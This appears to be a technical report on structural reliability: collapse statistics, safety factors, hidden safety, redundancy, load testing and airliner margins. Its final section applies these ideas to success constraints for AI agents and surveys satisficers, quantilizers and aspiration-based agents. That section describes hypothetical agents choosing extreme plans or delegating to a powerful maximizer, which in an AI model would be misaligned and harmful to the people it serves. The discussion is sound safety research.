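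The gap between calculated failure probabilities and observed collapse frequencies for bridges comes largely from events such as floods. A flood in Germany in July 2021 destroyed at least 62 bridges. In *Comparison of the collapse frequency and the probability of failure of bridges* (2019), Proske concludes that observed collapse frequencies meet current targets for dead and traffic loads, and that accidental loads, especially from water, are the main cause of collapse.

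### The study of buildings

The ratio for buildings comes from *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings* (Proske and Schmid, 2022), which uses 21 publications that calculate failure probabilities. Four deal with earthquakes, four with wind, four with general structural analysis, three with foundations, three with human error, two with fire and one with snow.

Proske and Schmid report that calculated probabilities range from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻¹ per year, although the lowest value in their table is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. A building would fail about once a decade at the top of that range and about once in ten billion billion years, far longer than the age of the universe, at the bottom. No observation of real buildings could confirm a probability that low, and even a small chance of almost any cause left out of the calculation would exceed it.

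The worldwide collapse frequency of 3.3 per million excludes collapses caused by earthquakes and floods, so Proske and Schmid compare it with the median calculated probability without accidental loads. That median is 10.6 per million, 3.2 times as high. The median of all the calculations, including those for earthquakes, is about 600 per million.

To compare this higher figure with real collapses, Proske and Schmid estimated how many buildings disasters such as earthquakes and floods destroy. Earthquakes destroyed between 30,000 and 115,000 houses a year from 2015 to 2020, or 23 to 88 per million, assuming there are 1.3 billion buildings in the world. They estimate that including earthquakes and floods multiplies the collapse frequency by 3 to 20, to about 10 to 66 per million. The calculated median is then roughly 9 to 60 times the observed frequency.

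Their range for this ratio is wider, from just under 1 to well over 20, because they put the highest collapse frequency at 700 per million. That figure seems to be a mistake, since 20 times 3.3 is 66. Even if it were right, the calculated probabilities would not be ten times too low.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

The structures in published calculations are not a random sample. Researchers choose towers exposed to typhoons, old buildings that someone has doubts about, or simple cases that suit a new method. Three of the 21 publications deal with human error, including de Haan and colleagues' simulation of how designers' mistakes affect a concrete beam, so the sample is not limited to calculations that leave out human error.

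Proske and Schmid acknowledge that their selection does not represent the world's buildings. The results span 18 powers of ten, so replacing a few publications could easily change the median by a factor of three, and the ratio of 3.2 might well have been 1 or 10.

The two numbers also measure different events. A calculated failure usually means that one part exceeds one limit state, which may leave the building standing and repairable. A collapse usually involves a sequence of such failures. If only one calculated failure in three led to a collapse, that alone would explain almost all of the ratio for buildings. But a building has many parts that could start a collapse, so a calculation for one part can greatly underestimate the risk to the whole building. It is unclear which effect is larger.

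Collapse frequencies also vary between countries. Proske and Schmid find high frequencies in several developing countries, which people often attribute to human error and lack of training. They argue that if this is right, a safety concept that generally excludes human error is of limited use there. Even within Europe, the collapse record of road bridges under traffic loads is noticeably different in Italy. Proske attributes the difference to poor maintenance, since the standards don't explain it.

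Another difficulty is that the number of collapses depends on the average failure probability, not the median. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 buildings have a yearly failure probability of 1 in a million, and the other has a serious hidden defect that raises its probability to 1 in 100. The median is 1 per million, but the average is about 11 per million. A perfect analysis of only the sound buildings would therefore give a median about 11 times lower than the average. This makes ratios above 1 somewhat surprising, and suggests that the calculations overestimate the failure probability of sound structures.

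A few extreme calculations can dominate an average, so averages do not solve the problem. For tunnels, Proske's ratio of medians is 2.47, but *Revised Comparison of Tunnel Collapse Frequencies and Tunnel Failure Probabilities* (Spyridis and Proske, 2021) reports that the mean of the calculated probabilities was about 100 times the observed frequency. The results of its 31 sets of calculations varied by up to six powers of ten.

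The observed collapse frequency is also uncertain. Spyridis and Proske collected 321 tunnel collapses, but owners and contractors rarely report failures publicly. Spyridis and Proske also calculated the frequency using a worldwide stock of 50,000 tunnels, although their best estimate was 125,000, which would make the frequency 2.5 times lower. About 92% of the collapses happened during construction, so the frequency mainly reflects the risk of building a tunnel rather than using one.

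Some engineers reject such comparisons altogether. They argue that conservative design makes real structures safer than calculated, while hidden defects and gross errors make them less safe, so calculated and observed probabilities should not be expected to match. Spyridis and Proske reply that committees already treat experience and calculation as equivalent by using either one to set partial factors. *Correction of collapse probability of bridges* uses collapse statistics to adjust the calculated probability for an individual bridge, based on features such as its material and structural system.

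The critics describe real biases, but these are a reason to investigate the difference rather than ignore it. A tenfold excess of collapses over the calculated number should still be visible in such data, yet Proske's book *The Collapse Frequency of Structures* finds that the median calculated probability of collapse is higher than the median observed frequency for practically every type of structure. This is fairly good evidence against a general tenfold excess, but much weaker evidence that buildings are three times as safe as calculated.

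### Errors in opposite directions

A calculation can give roughly the right total while being wrong about the causes. Suppose that errors outside the calculation cause 80% of building collapses, which is within the range of the survey estimates. Of the 3.3 collapses per million per year, errors would then cause about 2.6 and ordinary overloads about 0.7. The calculated rate for ordinary overloads is 10.6, about 16 times too high, and the calculation would omit most of the real collapses. Its total would still be within a factor of about three of the observed rate.

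In *On the Dependency Between Optimal Redundancy and Optimal Inspection of Structural Systems*, Beck, Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues (2025) argue that well-designed and well-maintained structures eventually fail because of shocks such as abnormal loads, unexpected failure modes and gross errors. A conventional reliability analysis evaluates a different event, in which an unusually high ordinary load meets an unusually low strength, and they argue that this is not typically how such structures fail. If they are right, the calculated probabilities and observed collapse rates mostly describe different events, and their agreement is partly a coincidence.

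*Fundamental Postulate in Structural Safety* (Ditlevsen, 1983) proposed describing a structure's safety with two separate numbers: the theoretical probability of failure without gross errors, and a measure of how prone the structure is to failing because of such errors. Optimization would then have to consider both, so designers would be less likely to overlook a high value of the second because the first was low. However, the second is much harder to estimate.

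An optimizer can remove the reserve created by conservative assumptions while leaving in place the causes of collapse that the model omits. In the example, suppose engineers adopt a more accurate model and use it to make buildings lighter, until ordinary overloads actually cause 10.6 collapses per million per year. Errors would still cause 2.6, so the total would be about 13 per million, four times the present rate, even though the calculated probability would be the same as before.

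Collapses from errors would probably increase too, because lighter buildings have less spare strength to absorb mistakes. For the steel bar in the previous section, reducing λ from 2.00 to 1.77 made failures from an underestimated load about nine times as common. If all collapses from errors rose by that much, the total in this example would be about 34 per million, or ten times the present rate. This estimate is pessimistic, because many errors are too large for extra strength to help and others are caught before anyone uses the building. Still, the common claim could become true of optimized structures even if it is false of existing ones.

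### No field record for RBDO

Most of the buildings and bridges in Proske's data were designed to ordinary codes, not with RBDO. Köhler notes that people regard such structures as safe and reasonably efficient.

Ordinary design adds strength in ways that an optimizer would try to avoid. Engineers round up to standard sizes and often use the same beam throughout a floor, even where a smaller one would be enough. Other people then check the drawings and inspect the work. The observed collapse frequency reflects both this extra strength and the checking, so the good record of existing structures does not show that structures designed exactly to a probability limit would do as well.

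RBDO designs directly to the probability limit, so it removes any margin that its model includes. An engineer following a code may also design to a limit, choosing the lightest beam that passes the code's check because clients want cheap buildings. But designs that only just pass such checks vary widely in β, as Köhler and colleagues found for the European rules, and conservative formulas add strength that the calculated values may not include.

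If an engineer runs RBDO with a code's conservative strength formulas, the design keeps the reserve those formulas provide, but it loses more of its reserve if the engineer replaces them with accurate simulations. The engineer can also keep the code's minimum sizes and checking procedures. A structure designed by RBDO is therefore not necessarily less safe than an ordinary one, but engineers have to show its safety separately.

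Nobody seems to have published collapse statistics for a group of real structures designed by RBDO, so there appears to be no field evidence to compare with the calculated probabilities. The checks described in earlier sections are simulations. A simulation can show that an optimizer missed its target within the model, but not that the model omits an important cause of collapse.

Confirming a very low collapse rate by observation would take a long time. If no structure in a group collapses, the 95% upper confidence limit on the yearly collapse rate is about 3 divided by the number of structure-years observed. To show that the rate is below 10 per million, engineers would need about 300,000 structure-years without a collapse, such as 10,000 buildings standing for 30 years. Ruling out a rate of 100 per million would take 1,000 buildings over the same period. Even if the rate were 100 per million,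 a group of 300 buildings would have about a 41% chance of going 30 years without a collapse.

*Silos*, an article on how failures have shaped the design of storage silos, likewise points out that too few buildings and bridges collapse to calibrate theoretical models. Silos fail often enough to provide a better test. The article concludes that their failures support the use of partial factors, but that many come from influences that standards do not properly consider. This evidence covers code-based design but not designs optimized to a probability limit.

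New kinds of bridges give another reason for caution. Proske describes how French engineers built more than 200 cable bridges within a few years from 1830, and how enthusiasm for them faded after the Basse-Chaîne bridge collapsed in 1850, killing over 200 people. Enthusiasm for steel box girder bridges also faded after several collapses around 1970. These examples show that engineers cannot assume a new type of structure will be as safe as older ones. However, they are not examples of RBDO, and Proske chose them because they ended badly, so they can't be used to estimate how often new designs fail.

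## Margins that engineers keep: safety factors, redundancy and checking

A reliability analysis could in principle cover every uncertainty about a structure, because engineers can form a degree of belief about anything. Vrouwenvelder points out that in practice they also use other tools, including quality assurance and rules to stop local damage from spreading. Most still use safety factors too, which some reliability theorists wanted to abolish.

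### Should a probability replace the factor?

The ratio of a bar's strength to its load is uncertain, so it has a distribution of possible values. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that a safety factor only marks a central point of this distribution, such as the mean or median, and has no other engineering significance. As in the steel bar example, the same factor can correspond to very different failure probabilities, depending on the scatter. The paper therefore proposes replacing the factor with the failure probability, which can also distinguish structures with spare load paths from those without.

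Safety factors can also waste material. Even after calibration, a code's factors protect some structures far more than others, and raising them all to strengthen the weakest would make the rest heavier for little benefit. This problem is especially serious for aircraft. Hernández, Díaz and colleagues, in *Uncertainty And Reliability In Aircraft Design And Optimization*, reject larger factors as a way to improve safety because they would require an unacceptable amount of material.

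Another objection to safety factors is that they depend on experience. *Probabilistic Analysis of Aircraft Using Multi-Fidelity Aerodynamics Databases* (2022) points out that the factors for aircraft come from conventional designs, which are a poor guide to unconventional ones. It instead simulates a certification manoeuvre many times and counts how often the aircraft fails to complete it. In one example, this method determines how far the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll an aircraft, must deflect for a success rate of 95% or 100%. The failure rate rose when new aerodynamic data replaced the original data, which had overestimated the aircraft's performance. A deflection that only just achieved 95% in the first simulations would have missed the requirement.

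Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, answer that it should not. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. A probabilistic analysis can determine how much protection a structure needs only if the dangers have meaningful probabilities.
2. In most applications, uncertainty prevents the analysis from giving an objective probability of failure or value of damage, and some dangers have no meaningful probability at all.
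3. A safety factor doesn't require these probabilities, because it adds strength that can help against dangers nobody has quantified.
4. Engineers therefore need both methods. Probabilities are useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures, while factors are indispensable against dangers that engineers can't quantify.

Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) had already described coping with such dangers as one purpose of safe design in general, alongside reducing the estimated probability of injury.

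A Bayesian would say that every danger has a meaningful probability, but if that probability is little more than a guess, so is the amount of steel calculated from it. Vrouwenvelder, for example, suggests that a reasonable estimate of the initial damage could allow structural optimization to cover robustness. Beck's latent failure probability similarly puts a single number on all the unknown ways to lose a part, but nobody knows that number, and the lightest truss in the earlier example depended heavily on it.

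Safety factors protect against only some unquantified dangers. Extra strength doesn't help, for example, when a truck knocks down the bar's frame. Engineers also can't tell from the existence of unquantified dangers how large a factor should be. They usually decide that from experience, which they lack for a new kind of structure.

Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, regard safety factor rules as methods for reaching decisions from incomplete data, not as criteria for what makes a decision right. On this view, a bar can pass the safety factor check and still be a bad design, and an engineer who learns more about the load may have good reason to depart from the usual factor.

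Engineers can also combine the two methods. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) proposed pairing an allowable risk with a separate factor for incomplete knowledge. The nuclear industry uses a similar mixture. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Use and Development of Probabilistic Safety Assessments at Nuclear Facilities* (2019) describes probabilistic assessment as a necessary complement to traditional deterministic analysis. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Guidance for the Definition and Application of Probabilistic Safety Criteria* (2010) says that strict use of probabilistic criteria is unusual because the assessments contain so many uncertainties.

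Doorn and Hansson's conclusion therefore holds for dangers that extra strength can resist. Other dangers require different kinds of margin, and some of the strength that protects existing structures comes from sources other than the stated safety factors.

### Hidden safety

Code writers keep their formulas simple so that engineers can use them easily, and they usually simplify in the cautious direction. *Structural design code of the 21th century*, a project description from the Technical University of Munich, calls the resulting extra strength "hidden safety".

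Suppose a code's formula gives a mean load of 110 kilonewtons for our bar when the true mean is 100. An engineer who applies a central safety factor of 1.77 will choose a bar whose true λ is 1.95, with a failure probability of about 0.7 in 100,000. If a more accurate formula gives the correct load and the factor stays the same, the engineer will choose a thinner bar with a failure probability of 7.2 in 100,000, about ten times as high.

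A better model can also make structures safer. A crude formula that overestimates loads on average will still underestimate them for some structures, and those are the most likely to fail. An accurate model makes fewer such errors. *On the edge of structural code development* (Teichgräber, 2024) works out, for wind and traffic loads in the Eurocodes, whether this gain outweighs the safety lost by removing the average overestimate.

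He measures hidden safety by calculating the failure probability of a structure designed to the code twice, once with the code's models and once with the most accurate models available. The difference depends on the structure as well as the formula, so he studies sets of structures.

For wind, the Eurocode multiplies four quantities: the wind pressure at a standard height, an exposure coefficient for the terrain and the structure's height, a force coefficient for its shape, and a structural factor for its size and vibration. The advanced method relies on long-term wind measurements at the site and wind tunnel tests on a scale model. Teichgräber assumes that the true values average 80% of the code's for pressure and exposure, 90% for the force coefficient and 100% for the structural factor. Records from 265 German weather stations support the figure for pressure, with an average of 82%, but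 he found no data to check the figures for exposure and the structural factor.

He then compared designs in six material categories, replacing the four parts of the wind model first one at a time and then all together. The figures are averages relative to designs made with the Eurocode's model.

| Part of the wind model replaced | Required strength | Failure probability | Extra factor on wind to restore safety | Required strength with that factor |
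| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wind pressure | 0.80 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| Exposure coefficient | 0.84 | 3.05 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| Force coefficient | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| Structural factor | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| All four | 0.62 | 4.22 | 1.20 | 0.70 |

Measuring the wind pressure at the site reduced the required strength by 20% but made failure only 8% more likely, because it removed many large errors. Using a better exposure coefficient reduced the required strength by less and tripled the failure probability. The code's exposure formula is as cautious on average as its wind pressure values, but Teichgräber assumes the formula is more precise, so there were fewer large errors to remove.

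With all four replaced, failure became about four times as likely. He proposes multiplying the usual partial factor on wind by a further 1.20. This restores the original average failure probability, about 3 in 100,000 per year, and still reduces the required strength by 30%. The structures are just as safe with less strength because a larger share of it goes where the wind is strongest.

The saving in material may be smaller, since the comparison leaves out limits on bending and vibration, which often determine the size of a part. The adjustment also restores reliability only against the risks included in the calculation. A part that used to be much stronger than the wind required could survive many mistakes about its other loads or in its construction, and it loses some of that protection.

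Teichgräber compared designs for 27 cases of a concrete motorway bridge, with one to three spans of 15, 20 or 25 metres and light, medium or heavy traffic. He simulated 100 years of traffic from measurements on German motorways. Designs based on these simulated loads needed 29% less reinforcing steel than designs based on the Eurocode's loads, but their calculated probability of collapse was typically about six million times as high.

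Even after that increase, the bridges with less steel had calculated probabilities of failure of about 1 in 10 million or lower, well below EN 1990's yearly target of about 1 in a million. But the lost reserve was not all surplus. At such low probabilities, collapses are much more likely to come from causes outside the calculation, and some of the lost steel would have helped against those. Teichgräber did not calculate an adjusted factor for this case.

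He also used a simpler model to study 10,000 hypothetical bridges designed with the Eurocode's traffic loads. Their average yearly failure probability was 4.9 in 100 million, which rose to 1,100 in 100 million when traffic loads grew by 30%. Under the heavier traffic, 69% of the bridges passed a check that used an accurate traffic model. Those bridges had an average failure probability of 1.7 in 100 million, so the check picked out safe ones. But when he used an accurate model to design new bridges for the original traffic, the average was 31 in 100 million, more than six times that of the Eurocode designs.

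The difference comes from surplus strength. An existing bridge passes if it has at least the strength required under the accurate model, and many have much more. Checking leaves this surplus in place, but using the model to find the cheapest new design produces a bridge with exactly the required strength. Teichgräber found that checking can also become unsafe if the new model is hardly more precise than the old one.

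### Ronan Point and the loss of a member

A structure with strong parts can still fail by progressive collapse, in which the loss of one part brings down others. In 1968, a gas explosion in a kitchen on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a 22-storey block of flats in London, blew out an exterior wall panel. Without its support, the structure above collapsed up to the roof, and the falling debris broke through the floors below almost to the ground.

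Leyendecker and Burnett (1976), in *The Incidence of Abnormal Loading in Residential Buildings*, a study from the US National Bureau of Standards, explain why the collapse surprised engineers. During the Second World War, British buildings with steel or concrete frames had withstood bombs well because the frame could bridge over a destroyed section. Many engineers came to believe that any building designed to the codes would do the same. Newer types of building also met the codes and were often cheaper, but some lacked the continuity of a frame and the solid partition walls that had given extra support. The codes had never required this extra safety, so designers could easily lose it without noticing.

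A larger safety factor is a poor substitute for this reserve. Leyendecker and Burnett cite an argument by Ligtenberg that explosions and collisions can push on a structure in completely different directions from ordinary loads. A wall panel that can carry twice the weight of the floors above is not necessarily better at resisting pressure from inside the room.

Designers can prepare for such events in two main ways. They can make important parts strong enough to withstand a specified accident, or give the load another path if a part fails. Under British rules introduced in 1970, designers of buildings with five or more storeys had to show that the building would survive the loss of any one structural member with only limited damage, or make that member strong enough to resist a pressure of 34 kilonewtons per square metre. Leyendecker and Burnett cite a British survey of 122 severe gas explosions,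 of which at most four exceeded this pressure.

They estimated that the United States had about 18 gas explosions per million dwellings in 1970, of which 1.6 caused severe damage. Bombs caused severe damage about 0.2 times per million dwellings. Vehicles hit buildings about 600 times per million dwellings, but only around 1% of these collisions were severe. The figures are rough, because they extrapolated the gas estimate from the number of reported leaks and counted damage as severe if repairs exceeded a certain cost.

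At the American rate, a block with 110 flats, about the size of Ronan Point, would have a 0.9% chance of a severe gas explosion in 50 years. If every such explosion caused a progressive collapse, the probability of collapse from this cause alone would be more than 100 times EN 1990's usual target of 7.2 in 100,000.

Designing a structure to survive the loss of a member protects it against many hazards that nobody has listed. The designer doesn't need to know whether the member will fail because of an explosion, a truck or a joint with most of its dowels missing. Vrouwenvelder considers completely unforeseeable hazards very rare and is more concerned about those that people forget, neglect or underestimate. Robustness rules help against these when the initial damage is local. They do little against a mistake that weakens every member, or against wind that twists an entire bridge deck, as at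 Tacoma Narrows.

Designing for a specified accident depends on choosing a realistic one. Björnsson (2015), in *Holistic approach in engineering design*, simulated lorries hitting a concrete bridge column designed for the Eurocode's impact forces and found that the column was not safe enough. Björnsson also doubts that any absolute measure of robustness means much when the uncertainties are so large, and would rather have engineers assess the accident risks of each bridge.

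An optimizer could also use up redundancy to save material. Ordinary codes check one part at a time and don't account for alternative load paths. Teichgräber proposes an additional factor that would even out calculated reliability by allowing weaker parts in structures whose overall reliability exceeds the target and requiring stronger parts in structures that fall short. But he calculates overall reliability from ordinary loads and strengths, so the factor could remove reserves that a structure would need after an explosion.

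### Checking, inspection and load tests

Safety factors and redundancy help a structure survive mistakes, while checking is meant to find mistakes before they do harm. Checking can work even when a mistake is far too large for any reasonable margin to absorb. At Jyväskylä, for example, someone could have found the mistake by counting the dowels in the joint.

There is little direct evidence of how many errors independent checking removes. Dutch inspectors and engineers have reported many design mistakes they found before construction, but these reports can't show how many they missed. De Haan and colleagues' simulation of a designer checking their own work relied on subjective error rates. Vrouwenvelder notes that methods for analysing human error are improving but remain largely separate from structural reliability analysis, so engineers can't yet calculate how much extra steel would improve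 reliability as much as a good check.

A check is also less useful if the checker repeats the designer's assumptions. Someone who reviewed the Sleipner A platform with the same crude computer model would have found the same incorrect shear forces. A separate model, or even a rough hand calculation, has a better chance of exposing such an error.

Engineers continue checking a structure after construction by inspecting it. To interpret the results, they need to know how likely the inspection method is to detect a crack and how accurately it measures one. In an example from Vrouwenvelder, an inspection in year 10 finds a crack somewhat worse than expected. The calculated β rises at first, because the engineer now knows more about the structure, but later falls below the original prediction. An inspection is worth paying for only if its result could change what the owner does, for example by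 prompting repairs or limits on the structure's use.

A load test measures strength more directly. Suppose we hang 130 kilonewtons from every new bar once and discard any that break. With λ = 1.77, about one bar in 260 breaks. If the test doesn't damage the others, their failure probability falls from 7.2 to about 0.38 in 100,000. Making every bar 13% thicker would have nearly the same effect.

The test would also catch practically every bar with half its intended strength, whatever made it weak. It would not show whether the bar will rust or whether a later owner will hang something much heavier from it. Vrouwenvelder calls a load test the ultimate test, but warns engineers to consider carefully what remains uncertain afterwards.

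### How airliners combine margins

Airliners use nearly all of these margins, and researchers have tried to estimate how much some of them contribute. *Including the Effects of Future Tests in Aircraft Structural Design* (Acar, Haftka and colleagues, 2009) describes the main American requirements. The structure must withstand 1.5 times the limit load. Designers must also assume conservative material strengths, such as a value that 90% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence. The manufacturer must then test the structure for certification.

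Acar, Kale and colleagues (2006), in *Structural Safety Measures for Airplanes*, calculate that the safety factor of 1.5 alone would give a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Our steel bar falls in the same range, with a failure probability of 0.28% at λ = 1.50. Airplane structures actually fail about once in 100 million flight segments.

| Safety measures | Probability of structural failure |
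| --- | --- |
| Factor of 1.5 alone, calculated | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Factor, conservative material strengths and certification test, calculated | About 1 in 10 million |
| Airliners in service, observed | About 1 in 100 million per flight segment |

The middle row comes from *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety*, in which Acar, Kale and Haftka used a simple model of a representative part. They suggest that conservative load specifications and redundancy may account for the remaining difference. On these figures, most of an airliner's safety comes from measures other than the factor of 1.5. But the exact shares depend on the size of the errors assumed in the model. The 2009 calculations, for example, assume load errors of at most 10%, whereas the engineers of Sleipner A underestimated the forces by nearly half.

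Acar and colleagues separate errors, which affect every aircraft of a given model, from variability between individual aircraft. A certification test mainly catches errors. If a design mistake makes all our bars 25% weaker than intended, loading one to 150 kilonewtons will break it about 90% of the time and expose the mistake. The same test on one bar of a sound design tells us almost nothing about the occasional weak bar in a later batch, which quality control has to catch.

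Certification tests have been found most effective when safety factors are low and most of the uncertainty comes from errors. In the dissertation *Aircraft Structural Safety*, Acar found that certification testing improved safety more than larger safety factors did, but that even a small reduction in errors was better than testing. In the dissertation's examples, reducing variability helped even more.

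Such comparisons are a good use of probabilities because they help engineers decide which margins to pay for. RBDO normally treats uncertainty as fixed at the design stage, even though later tests will reduce it. In the 2009 study, Acar and colleagues instead include planned tests in the design problem, so that a manufacturer can compare the cost of more tests with the cost of carrying extra weight. They assumed three tests on structural elements and 50 on small samples of material, and found that the element tests had more influence.

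Tests can also give false confidence. In 1954, two Comet jet airliners broke up in flight after 1,286 and 903 flights because fatigue cracks had spread from openings in the fuselage. TU Delft's lecture slides *Design & certification approach* note that cracks had appeared in a full-scale test only after 16,000 cycles. The test fuselage had earlier been put under a higher pressure, which made it more resistant to fatigue than the aircraft in service. The slides also list trends that left less room for such errors, including higher cabin pressures, stronger materials with poor fatigue resistance, and more accurate methods that permitted smaller safety factors.

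Aircraft designers now also plan for parts that crack or fail. TU Delft's *Main Takeaways on Safety design Philosophies* describes fail-safe design, in which a structure has enough redundancy to keep its required strength for some time after a main part fails. Damage-tolerant design, which entered certification requirements in 1978 according to TU Delft's *Safety Philosophies* (2018), allows cracks to grow but requires the structure to carry its expected loads until someone finds the cracks. The margin is the time between when an inspection can detect a crack and when the crack becomes critical, and inspections must be frequent enough to fall within that period.

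### Pressure to use less material

Construction in the European Union uses 1.2 to 1.4 billion tonnes of material a year, about 3 tonnes per person, according to Teichgräber. It also causes a large share of greenhouse gas emissions, so he considers it crucial to find designs that use less material but are just as safe.

Shortages have led to similar cuts before. In the early 20th century, the British safety factor for reinforcing steel was 2.0. With steel scarce in 1939, the British Standards Institution reduced it to 1.6 for bending and 1.8 for direct tension. After the war, engineers considered the lower values reasonable, and the factor became 1.7 for both. The old factor was probably higher than necessary, but collapses are so rare that a few years of experience could not have shown exactly how low it could safely go.

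Savings are easier to justify when engineers also reduce uncertainty or move strength to where a structure needs it, as in Teichgräber's wind example. The risk grows when they cut several reserves at once. Teichgräber studies hidden safety and redundancy separately, and his redundancy calculations assume that the code's load and strength models are accurate. A committee that made both changes would need to recalculate their combined effect, because one reserve may have been making up for the lack of another.

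Checking and testing use little material, so reducing carbon is no reason to cut them. They may even allow thinner parts, as the load test on the bar shows. The following table compares the margins by the errors they cover and the resources they use.

| Margin | Covers best | Covers poorly | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated safety factor | Ordinary variation and moderate mistakes in loads or strength | Very large mistakes and dangers that strength cannot resist | Material and carbon in every structure |
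| Hidden safety | The same errors, by an unknown and uneven amount | The same dangers, and it can disappear when models improve | Material and carbon, often where they are least useful |
| Redundancy | Loss of one part from almost any cause | A load or mistake that affects many parts at once | Extra members and stronger connections |
| Independent checking | Mistakes of any size that a fresh look can find | Assumptions that the checker shares | Skilled time |
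| Inspection in use | Cracks, corrosion and other slow damage | Sudden failures and damage in hidden places | Repeated visits and time out of service |
| Load testing | Weakness from any cause, up to the test load | Heavier loads and later deterioration | Equipment, time and parts that break |

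## Writing a success constraint for an AI agent

Developers could write a success constraint for an agent by following the same steps as structural engineers. They would define success, decide how to estimate its probability, set the required probability p, let the agent search for the cheapest plan, and choose which margins to keep. The agent's problem is then:

minimize c(plan) subject to P(success | plan) ≥ p

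Few published proposals have exactly this form, but several come close.

### Agents that settle for good enough

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) explains why satisficing may not make an agent's behaviour modest. An agent that maximizes its chance of having made a million paperclips can never be completely sure that it counted correctly, so it keeps counting and making more. Requiring only a 95% chance removes its reason to continue, but doesn't exclude extreme plans, since they also reach 95%.

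*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of work by Jessica Taylor, gives the related objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer, because maximizing is a very effective way to get a good enough result.

Choosing the plan that takes the least effort partly answers both objections, since extreme plans usually take more work. But if only the agent's own effort counts, the plan that takes the least effort might be to hand the job to a powerful maximizer.

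Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top share, q. According to MIRI, the expected harm from a quantilizer is at most 10 times that from the base distribution when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01. These limits hold because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If one in 10,000 actions drawn from the base distribution is disastrous in a way nobody foresaw, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes such an action at most 1% of the time.

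A success-constrained agent could have the same guarantee if it chose at random among the ordinary plans that reach p, instead of taking the one that uses the fewest resources. If 20% of ordinary plans reach a 95% chance of success, harm is at most five times as likely as with an ordinary plan. If only 1% reach 99%, harm could be up to 100 times as likely, so a stricter requirement weakens the guarantee. A search for the plan that uses the fewest resources has no such guarantee, because it can select a plan that a person would almost never choose.

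The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* explains the underlying assumption that people who specify a task may forget some possible failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Committees make a similar assumption when they calibrate a design code to existing buildings, because they rely on past practice to cover dangers missing from the calculation.

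MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition is a problem because the increases in probability multiply. If an agent makes ten decisions and each time picks from the top tenth of actions, a particular harmful combination can become ten billion times as likely.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that gives an agent a range of acceptable results, called an aspiration, instead of something to maximize. One example is buying ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each. The algorithm works out which average results the agent can reach from each situation, and after every step it sets a new aspiration within that range. The average result then meets the original aspiration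 if the agent's model of the world is correct.

One special case is very close to a success constraint. The user lists desired events, each with a minimum probability, and undesired events, each with a maximum probability. For example, the user might require at least a 95% chance of delivery by Friday and at most a 0.1% chance of disrupting another customer's order.

Many plans usually fulfill an aspiration, and Dima and colleagues suggest choosing among them with safety criteria, such as how far an action departs from a default policy, rather than by minimizing effort. They advise against fully minimizing any of these criteria, because they see optimization itself as a source of unintended consequences. Instead, the agent picks an action at random with weights proportional to exp(−kg), where g is the action's total penalty and k sets how strongly penalties count. They argue that a random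 action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. This is plausible when most acceptable actions are harmless, but a very demanding aspiration may leave mainly intrusive ones.

There seems to be little work from 2025 or 2026 on agents that minimize effort while meeting a required probability of success. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) addresses the related problem of acting on uncertain predictions. It aims for a balance between avoiding all action, which is safe but useless, and maximizing expected utility, which can carry a significant risk of a bad outcome.

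### Ideas borrowed from engineering safety

Kush Varshney has borrowed most directly from engineers. His paper *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) argues that training a model to minimize its average error is not enough when it makes few decisions and its mistakes can do serious harm. If doctors will use a diagnostic model on only a handful of patients, its largest error matters more than its average error.

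Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, adapt four strategies from general work on engineering safety by Moeller and colleagues: removing hazards, keeping reserves, failing safely, and procedural safeguards such as audits. Their counterpart to a safety factor is the largest value of this ratio over all the conditions considered:

R(h, θ) / R*(θ)

θ stands for the unknown conditions, R(h, θ) is the expected loss of model h under those conditions, and R*(θ) is the loss of the best model anyone could choose knowing θ. Keeping the largest ratio of R(h, θ) to R*(θ) small ensures that the model never does much worse than necessary. This ratio covers only the conditions included in θ, whereas extra steel can also help against dangers that nobody has listed.

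Other researchers have applied the idea of a target probability to the decisions of AI companies rather than the plans of agents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses limits on how likely and how severe a harm may be before a company must add safety measures. For comparison, it cites the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing.

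Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. For now, they want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, and to use risk thresholds to help set them.

Companies have not gone much further since. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that thresholds are still largely qualitative or based on capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework a score of 16% for setting a risk tolerance. The framework gets partial credit for defining severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars), but the paper calls for a maximum acceptable risk, ideally with probabilities.

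None of these proposals draws on RBDO. Varshney and Alemzadeh take safety factors from mechanical systems, while Koessler and colleagues reviewed thresholds in aviation, nuclear power, aerospace, shipping and the handling of hazardous materials. Taylor, and Dima and colleagues, start from decision theory and planning. The comparison below between agents and structures is therefore this report's own reasoning.

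### From a definition of success to a value of p

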